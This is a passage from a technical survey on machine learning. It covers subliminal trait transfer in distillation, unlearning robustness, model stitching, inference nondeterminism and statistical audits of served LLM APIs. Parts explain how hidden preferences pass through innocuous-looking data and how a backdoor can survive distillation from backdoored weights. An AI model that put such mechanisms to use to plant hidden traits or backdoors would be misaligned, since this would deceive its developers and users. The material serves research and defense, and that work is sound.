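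Hadley and Gultepe conclude instead that transfer depends on accidental connections in the weights, which the teacher and student share. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used this noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They reason that noise should have weakened the signal if the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives. Their conclusion would be stronger if transfer also fell when the teacher and student had different noise, a test they suggest but did not run.

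Blank and colleagues also attribute the signal to meaningless side effects, but the two accounts differ over what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe biased some teachers with a steering vector and others with an instruction. Students of the steered teachers learned something very close to the vector, at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of the instructed teachers acquired the preference at least as strongly in some cases, but the researchers found no such vector in them.

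A difference in how the two groups computed their vectors weakens this comparison. Hadley and Gultepe searched for a vector computed from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the instruction itself. A student could have learned the second vector without resembling the first. Another of Hadley and Gultepe's tests avoids this problem. They froze the student's weights and trained only a single added vector on numbers generated by the instructed teachers, and the preference did not reliably transfer. This result counts against the steering-vector account, but they placed the vector at one fixed layer and mostly used different models from Blank and colleagues, so the disagreement remains open.

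Nief and colleagues emphasize the training method. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt but in only 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. Testing a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

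Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three language models when they trained all the weights. But LoRA cannot be essential to the effect, because the digit classifiers showed it without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer in a language model when they trained all the weights. Their model had only 160 million weights, so training all the weights may still suppress the effect in larger models.

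### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with thousands of students. They used small models from the Pythia family and an OLMo family of about 1 billion weights, some of which shared their initial weights or the order of their training data and some of which did not. They first fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained students on its number lists. They measured the effect as the increase in the probability of the animal's name, compared with a matching control student:

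| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median effect in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
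| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians include only students whose probability for the animal was higher than that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, nearly all runs met this condition, so the median of 35.3 points is close to the typical effect. When they were Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, the median of 0.8 points covers only the best fifth of runs. The typical effect over all those runs was probably smaller, so the two medians probably understate the difference.

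The weak effect is still real. In the last group of Pythia models, 5,010 runs beat every control. By chance, more than 586 would do so only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, although a shared start makes it far stronger. A few runs between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order had large effects, up to 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

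With soft labels, by contrast, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities, and preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues had removed animals from the text, but the teacher still gave animal words a higher probability, and the student learned from this. When they excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained between a 160-million-weight teacher and a 410-million-weight student. Most of this transfer between models is therefore ordinary imitation of the teacher's probabilities, which filtering the text cannot prevent.

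Tang and colleagues also tested which part of the number lists carries the signal. They replaced the numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers but no other pattern. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models lost most of the effect when they shuffled the numbers, so the importance of order seems to vary between models. Number frequencies have no connection to elephants in themselves, so the connection must come from the student's weights.

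A student can acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favorite colors, animals or cities, and measured how much the probability of every possible answer rose. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of another answer rose more than that of the teacher's favorite, and the other answer was often related, such as green when the teacher preferred emerald. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait may therefore underestimate what it acquired from the teacher.

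### Distilling a model after unlearning

Unlearning usually suppresses an ability without removing it from the weights. Rounding the weights or training them a little further can undo the suppression. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a new student distilled from such a model would copy its behavior without acquiring the underlying ability.

The first experiment, an ideal case, used two models of the same design, each with 100 million weights. One was trained on English and Korean text, the other on English alone. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs until the KL divergence was close to zero.

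The researchers then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean. The student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the student that had started from random weights, which learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. An experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean had the same result. Before fine-tuning, the two students had nearly identical outputs, including on Korean text, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the difference in their weights.

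In practice, no ideal teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues made one by applying an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model. They then distilled this teacher into a student with random weights. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the student relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the teacher did. The slowdown was smallest for a method that had separated the two kinds of arithmetic poorly. It kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and left 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

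Training a student from random weights is expensive. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

The student starts as a copy of the unlearned model when α = 0 and with completely random weights when α = β = 1. Larger values of α made the unwanted ability harder to recover but required more training to restore the wanted abilities. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation.

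The results were less clear for a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to weapons from the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. Relearning slowed, but the score on MMLU fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training used.

### Traits in the outputs and traits in the weights

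These results seem to conflict, since distillation passes on a hidden preference but leaves a suppressed ability behind. The student's starting weights explain most of the difference:

| Teacher's trait | Student starts from the original model's weights | Student starts from unrelated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior that the outputs on the training inputs display | Usually transfers, with imperfect agreement | Usually transfers, with imperfect agreement |
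| Preference that leaves only faint statistical traces in the outputs | Often transfers strongly | Sometimes transfers, usually weakly |
| Ability that unlearning has suppressed | Remains in the weights and returns quickly with training | Mostly stays behind |

Only the traits in the first row can be learned from the teacher's outputs by almost any capable student. If the labels are soft, these traits include preferences that appear only in the probabilities of words the teacher never wrote. For the second row, the outputs contain a signal, but what a student learns from it depends on the student's weights. For the third, the outputs don't show the ability at all.

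How strongly the student picks up a teacher's preference also depends on the training inputs. Li and colleagues used the same teacher, which favored cats, to generate different kinds of text. The student named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after replies to medical questions. They argue that random inputs expose more of the directions in which the teacher's weights had changed. A simpler possibility is that a medical question largely determines its answer, so an irrelevant preference has less effect on the wording.

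The formula for the student's first step implies the same thing. A change in the teacher's weights that is flat on the training inputs makes HΔ zero, so it gives the student nothing to learn from. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in those inputs could be such a change. A student with unrelated starting weights would then be unlikely to acquire it. A student that starts from the backdoored weights already has it, and training to match the teacher's outputs need not remove it.

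## Joining two networks: what model stitching shows about internal similarity

Two networks can give nearly identical outputs and still differ inside, as the two students distilled from the English-only teacher did. Model stitching compares the insides of two networks by joining the first layers of one to the last layers of the other. If the joined network works, the second half can use the activations that the first half produces.

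### The procedure and its controls

The network that supplies the first layers is often called the sender and the other one the receiver. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Cut both trained networks after a chosen layer.
2. Keep the sender's first part and the receiver's last part, and freeze their weights.
3. Put a small connector between them, usually a linear map plus a constant.
4. Train only the connector, most often to make the joined network give correct labels.
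5. Compare the joined network's error on new inputs with the receiver's own error.

The connector is needed because networks can keep the same information in different units. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) passed activations from one image classifier to another unchanged, and the error exceeded 99%.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the loss of performance the stitching penalty. If S₁ is the sender's first part, R₁ and R₂ are the two parts of the receiver, s is the connector and L is the test error, then

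penalty = min over s of L(R₂ ∘ s ∘ S₁) − L(R₂ ∘ R₁)

where ∘ means that the function on the right feeds the one on the left. If the receiver alone gets 5% of images wrong and the best joined network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 3 points. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's first layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own. Training may not find the best connector, so a measured penalty can be too high.

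A powerful connector could learn the task by itself, so experimenters also stitch from a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) describes this control as a measure of the connector's "unwanted learning". In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, random senders produced a high penalty, especially at late layers. By contrast, retraining all the receiver's remaining layers could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

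Another control inserts the same connector into a single network. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, where they joined large general-purpose vision models and tested them on a new task. They needed the control because the connector could adapt the models to that task. The joined models did better than either model with a connector inserted into it, so the extra trainable layer alone does not explain the gain.

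### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, as the receiver. On its own, it gets 43% of ImageNet images wrong. The table gives the error after they replaced its first layers with those of three other networks:

| Layers replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on scenes | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
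| 1–2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

They concluded that early layers compute general features of images, while later ones are more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different initial weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across six architectures, they could join the two networks at any tested layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. On ImageNet, they could also join networks trained with labels to networks that learned their features from unlabeled images, with a penalty of up to 5 points. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal features.

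Measures that compare activations directly gave less consistent results. One of them, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely two layers agree on which pairs of inputs are similar. For one pair of networks, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 (1 is a perfect match), while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues explain that adding 1,000 random numbers to a layer's activations would lower CKA, whereas a connector can discard them. But a connector can also discard meaningful information that the task doesn't need, so two networks with a low stitching penalty can still differ greatly in everything else they compute.

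### Stitches that work too well

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and joined every ordered pair at every combination of blocks, including blocks at different depths. Each sender layer fitted nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to fit only a few nearby ones. An activation from near the end of one network could enter near the start of another, pass through most of the processing a second time, and still lead to the right answer. Stitching mostly failed with random networks, so the connector had not simply learned the task.

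The researchers offered two explanations. Late layers might keep all the information that early layers need, or the connector might create unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. Their test of the second explanation was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for it. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then checked how often each method picked the right layer as most similar. The right layer is the layer itself within one network, or the layer in the same position when comparing two networks.

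| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Stitching, connector trained on labels | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, connector trained to match activations | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

When the connector was trained on labels, a layer often seemed more similar to another layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize activations that a given layer does not normally produce. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the connector's output from the receiver's normal activations, even though the joined network was accurate. This sometimes happened even when the connector joined a layer to itself and was initialized to pass activations through unchanged.

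Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two halves have little in common. They replaced the sender with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each ImageNet class, and joined it to an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 100% at the three latest joints and below 5% at the two earliest. The intact classifier's accuracy on real images was 76%. Each cluster of noise identified a class, so the connector could turn it into an activation that the receiver assigned to that class.

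Joining a digit classifier to itself also worked when the connector was trained on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. It worked especially well in the later layers. Some stitches failed. A sender trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49% in the ImageNet classifier. Clear separation between classes therefore seems to matter more than shared features.

### A connector between color and shape

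In another of Smith and colleagues' experiments, the sender had learned to recognize only background colors, and the receiver only gray digits. The images used to train and test the connector contained no digits, yet the joined network assigned each color to its digit class with 100% accuracy.

A smaller example shows what such a success can hide. Suppose that every training image is either a red circle (class A) or a blue square (class B). The sender computes only color, as c = +1 for red and −1 for blue. The receiver's first half computes only shape, as h = +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and its second half answers A if h is positive and B otherwise. The connector h = c joins them:

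| Image | c | Receiver's own h | Receiver alone | Joined network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | A | A |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | B | B |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | B | A |
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | A | B |

The penalty is zero on the two kinds of image in the training data. On the other two kinds, the joined network always disagrees with the receiver, and the two original networks always disagree with each other. These disagreements cannot show up on a test set that has the same link between color and shape as the training data.

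### Matching activations directly

Balogh and Jelasity recommend training the connector without labels. Direct matching chooses the connector that minimizes the average of

‖s(S₁(x)) − R₁(x)‖

which is the distance between the connector's output and the receiver's own activations for the same input x. When this method indicated high similarity in their experiments, the connector's output also looked normal to the detectors. But it would not expose the difference between color and shape. The connector h = c reproduces the receiver's activations exactly on red circles and blue squares, so the distance is zero.

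Direct matching can also leave errors that grow in later layers. Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text. The average distance between the connector's output and the target was only about 0.001 at the joint, but the difference at the receiver's last layer was much larger, especially when the networks were joined at an early layer. When they instead trained the connector to match the receiver's final features, that difference shrank and accuracy improved.

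Their results also show that stitching can fail because of how the connector was trained. When they joined DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 after the second layer, accuracy was 25.1% with a randomly initialized connector trained on labels, and 51.7% when they first trained the same connector to match the final features. Balogh and Jelasity argue that if even a method as permissive as label training fails, the failure can still be evidence that two networks differ. That holds only if the experimenters have searched thoroughly for a working connector.

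### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that one successful stitch does not establish functional similarity, meaning that two sets of activations contain the same information about a task. For example, a layer is itself a connector from its input to its output. If the layer discards information, though, no connector from the output back to the input can restore it.

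Their score therefore uses the worse of the two directions:

similarity = min(accuracy of A→B / accuracy of B, accuracy of B→A / accuracy of A)

If stitching from A to B keeps 98% of B's accuracy but stitching from B to A keeps 60% of A's, the similarity is 0.60. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of vision models, results for the two directions often differed substantially.

The score also depends on how detailed the task is. If two networks contain the same information about 100 fine classes, they also contain the same information about any broader groups of those classes. The reverse isn't always true, since both might recognize trees while only one can distinguish oaks from maples. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this on a dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups, with rare exceptions they attribute to imperfect training.

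Stitching in both directions detects when one network has lost information, but not when the two networks rely on different features. In the color and shape example, c = h works as well as h = c, so the score is a perfect 1.

### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, developed a test that can detect such a difference. For each training image, they create a substitute by adjusting random noise until it gives almost the same activations in the sender as the image does. They then train the connector on the substitutes, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary images.

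With the color sender, a substitute for a red circle must be red but can have any shape. If half of the red substitutes are circles and half are squares, the receiver's h averages zero for red, and likewise for blue. The best linear connector then always outputs zero, so the joined network cannot distinguish the classes.

A realistic version of the experiment used CIFAR-10. The receiver was trained on ordinary images, and the sender on images with an added colored pixel that revealed the class. The sender did little better than guessing on ordinary images. Standard stitching still indicated high similarity in the deep layers, whether the connector was trained on labels or on the receiver's outputs or activations. With the substitutes, similarity quickly fell to chance as the joint moved deeper. It fell less for networks that differed only in their initial weights.

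The substitutes appear to have kept what the sender uses, because connectors trained on them with the correct labels still worked well. But the substitutes are artificial images, so two networks could fail this test because of differences that rarely matter on natural images. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking the results.

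### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined language models of different sizes from the same family, using linear connectors trained mainly by direct matching. Their reported losses correspond to these perplexities:

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
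|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 37 | 23 | 54 | 67 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 21.5 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 12.4 | 10.6 | 26.6 | 15.3 |

Every joined model was worse than the smaller model on its own, and joining the smaller Gemma model to the larger one more than doubled the perplexity. The researchers describe the joined models' predictions as close to the originals', which is fair for the small GPT-2 joined to the medium one. These figures don't show how well the best possible connector would do, because direct matching can leave errors that later layers amplify.

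Where the two networks are joined also matters. *KLAS* (2026) joined the first blocks of a 1-billion-weight Llama model to later blocks of a 3-billion-weight one. Choosing joints where the two models' intermediate predictions were similar gave slightly better answers than choosing them by layer count.

Part of a model's internal state can transfer much better than the whole. *VERS* (2026) used linear maps to transfer a steering vector from a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model to models with up to 235 billion weights. At every size tested, the vector shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. A tool that explains the small model's activations in words and then reconstructs them from the explanation transferred only partly. It recovered 63% of the variation in the small model's activations, but only 33–39% in two larger models. A vector that works in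 both models is therefore weak evidence that the rest of their activations correspond.

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trained a connector to join layers from Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. They chose versions with the same vocabulary, depth and width to make the task easier. A model with Pythia's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27 answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone, although no combination matched Pythia. But the joined models became much worse at predicting the next word on Wikipedia articles, which were unlike the text used to train the connector.

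Even when a joined model writes fluently, one particular behavior can depend on which network supplied the first layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined language models to their own fine-tuned versions, without a connector because both versions had started from the same weights. All combinations of the Apertus model had similar perplexities, from 6.0 to 6.7. The researchers also tested a judgment about the authorship of textbook summaries, with a score on which zero means no ability to discriminate:

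| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +0.43 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | −0.50 |

The first eight layers of the two versions look nearly interchangeable by perplexity, but not for this judgment. A successful stitch shows that, on inputs like those tested, the sender's activations contain the information the task needs and a simple connector can put it into a form the receiver can use. It does not show that the two original networks use the same features, or that they would agree on other tasks or inputs.

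## Checking that a compressed, served or copied model is the same

How to check whether two models are the same depends on what the checker can see. A developer may have both weight files, while a customer usually sees only the text that a company's servers return. Someone who suspects that a rival copied a model may have two files in which every number differs.

### Comparing two files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, about half of which change when one bit of the file changes. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two weight files with matching hashes can be treated as identical. A developer can publish a model's hash so that anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against it.

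A mismatch provides much less information, because harmless and harmful edits both change the hash completely:

| Edit | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|
| Flip the last bit of one bfloat16 weight | Practically none (the weight changes by less than 1%) |
| Reorder the units of a hidden layer | None, apart from rounding |
| Store the same 16-bit values in 32 bits | None, if the software still calculates in the same way |
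| Round all weights to 4 bits | Small on average, but some answers flip |
| Add a backdoor by fine-tuning | None on most inputs, drastic on a few |

An auditor can sometimes undo harmless edits before computing the hash. For example, sorting each layer's units by a fixed rule, such as the total size of their weights, turns the original and a reordered copy into the same file. For a quantized copy, the auditor can round the original the same way and compare the results. This works well for round-to-nearest, which needs only simple arithmetic. It is harder for GPTQ, because the auditor needs the same calibration text and the matrix calculations can give slightly different results on another machine.

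If the hashes still differ, the auditor has to run both files on a probe set and measure the KL divergence and the flips. The auditor also needs a baseline, because the original's own outputs vary between machines. Suppose the original's outputs on two kinds of chip have a mean divergence of 0.0001. A divergence of 0.01 for the compressed copy would then come almost entirely from the compression, but a divergence of 0.0001 would not be evidence of a change.

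### Why the same weights produce different text

Even with greedy decoding, the same weights and prompt often give different text from one run to the next. The main reason, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), is that servers process requests from many users together in batches. Batch size affects how the software divides each sum among the chip's cores, and therefore the order of the additions.

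Because of rounding, the order in which a server adds numbers can change the total. In float16, (2,048 + 1) + 1 comes to 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) comes to 2,050. The order can vary with the number of requests the server processes together, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

Generating text rarely involves calculations that depend on the order in which parallel cores finish, though many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order for differences in output. Repeating a matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes the same distinction between variation from run to run, which is uncommon in language models, and variation that depends on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes most of the variation in SGLang, a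 serving program, to changing batch sizes.

Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The number format matters too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12, in percentage points:

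| Model and test | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The figure of 9.2 amounts to fewer than three answers, because AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions. The DeepSeek model also writes long chains of reasoning, so small differences have more chances to change a token. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the text continued with "have".

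### Making outputs reproducible

Thinking Machines rewrote the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) criticizes this approach as too restrictive. Its alternative is to generate text in the ordinary way, periodically replay the calculation in a fixed form, and roll back the text if the results differ. Only requests that need reproducible text require the extra computation.

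Neither method makes different types of chip give identical results. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested LayerCast with matrices of seven shapes on three types of Nvidia chip. No shape gave identical results on all three chips, although the differences were tiny.

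The paper's method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions based only on the matrices' shapes and uses only operations whose rounding follows a published standard. The results were identical to the last bit for all seven shapes, and the models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. ReproFuse covers the large matrix multiplications but not attention, so it does not guarantee identical text.

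Cooper and colleagues also found that some variation came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt format of Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different chips, though the answers would otherwise have been the same.

Changing the serving program can affect a model's output more than changing the chip. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same 16-bit weights on the same type of chip with six programs, using greedy decoding and one request at a time. Qwen3-4B's scores on GSM8K differed by 0.4 points across the programs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores ranged from 61.9% with Ollama, a program popular on home computers, to 78.5% with the reference program, and the two programs' final answers differed on 27% of the questions.

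Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most programs gave the same score in all 12 repetitions, so the differences between programs were systematic. Pape and colleagues attribute some of these differences to default settings for processing the logits. Anyone comparing a served model with the original therefore has to match the software and its settings as well as the weights.

### What benchmark scores and exact matches miss

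A company that serves a model through an API (an interface through which customers' programs send prompts and receive text) can save money by secretly using a quantized or smaller model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways for customers to detect this. The simplest is to run the original weights locally with greedy decoding and compare the text. Over 100 prompts, no API reply exactly matched the local one for either of two models, so this test would flag every provider, including any that served the original model.

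Benchmark scores have the opposite problem, because 8-bit copies score almost the same as the originals:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, 8-bit | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.2% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.2% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 86.9% |

Since the models picked tokens at random, their scores also varied between runs. Llama-3-70B's MMLU score had a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so two runs of the same model typically differ by about 0.2. The gap of 0.33 points is only slightly larger. The 3.8-point drop for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K is within the noise, since the original's score had a standard deviation of 4.7. A score also stays the same if equal numbers of answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A dishonest provider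 could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Asking a model what it is does not help much either. Models often named their family, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization got a reliable answer. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish an original model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, but the classifiers were right 49–52% of the time, no better than guessing.

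### Model equality testing

Statistical tests can detect smaller differences by comparing many replies at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as deciding whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from the API.
2. Collect as many from a trusted copy of the original model, with the same settings.
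3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Add the average similarity within the API's replies to the average within the trusted replies, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets.
5. Mix all the replies, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate. Repeat this many times.
6. Report a difference if the original result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

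If replies within each set match at 50% of positions and replies from different sets match at 40%, the distance in step 4 is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. For identical models, the distance would be close to zero.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models (watermarking changes word choice so that software can recognize the text later), the median power was 77.4%. These simulations compared tokens, which makes detection easier than comparing characters. The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were Wikipedia passages, so the fine-tuning had changed behavior well outside its subject.

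Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed significantly from those of the published weights. One service's version of Llama-3-8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The tests do not show what these services had changed, but Pape and colleagues' measurements suggest that a different serving program could be enough to cause such a difference in some cases.

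The test is weak at detecting light quantization. When Cai and colleagues used it to compare 8-bit copies with the originals, its power stayed below 0.2 for smaller models. It worked better for larger models, but did no better than chance when only 20% of replies came from the 8-bit copy.

### The rank-based test

Asking each prompt ten times also makes an audit easy to recognize. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a method that sends each prompt only once:

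1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API and keep one reply to each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Use the trusted copy to score every reply. At each position, rank all possible tokens by probability, take the logarithm of the rank of the token in the reply, and average over the reply.
4. Find where the API's reply falls among the 100 trusted scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
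5. Test whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly.

If the API uses the same model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the trusted ones, so about ten of the 100 fractions should lie between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A model that often picks words to which the original assigns low probability would produce too many fractions near 1.

Zhu and colleagues measured power while replacing between 0% and 100% of the replies with those of a quantized copy, and averaged over this range. A test that detected nothing would score about 0.05, its rate of false alarms:

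| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, equality test | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, equality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test can reliably detect 8-bit copies with this number of replies. Running the same trusted weights on a different type of chip rarely caused a false alarm.

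A trivial difference in output can mislead an auditor. The equality test flagged the Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the equality test flagged the model 21% of the time.

### Honest variation and partial substitution

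Both tests assume that the auditor knows the provider's settings. But honest providers choose different temperatures (which control how randomly tokens are chosen), penalize repeated words or add their own instructions, often without saying so. A dishonest provider may also use a substitute model for only some replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this situation. It assumes that a change of settings shifts all replies together, while a substitute model adds a few replies that remain unusual under any settings.

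The test scores each reply under the claimed model. A token's surprisal is −ln(probability), so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The score of a reply is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

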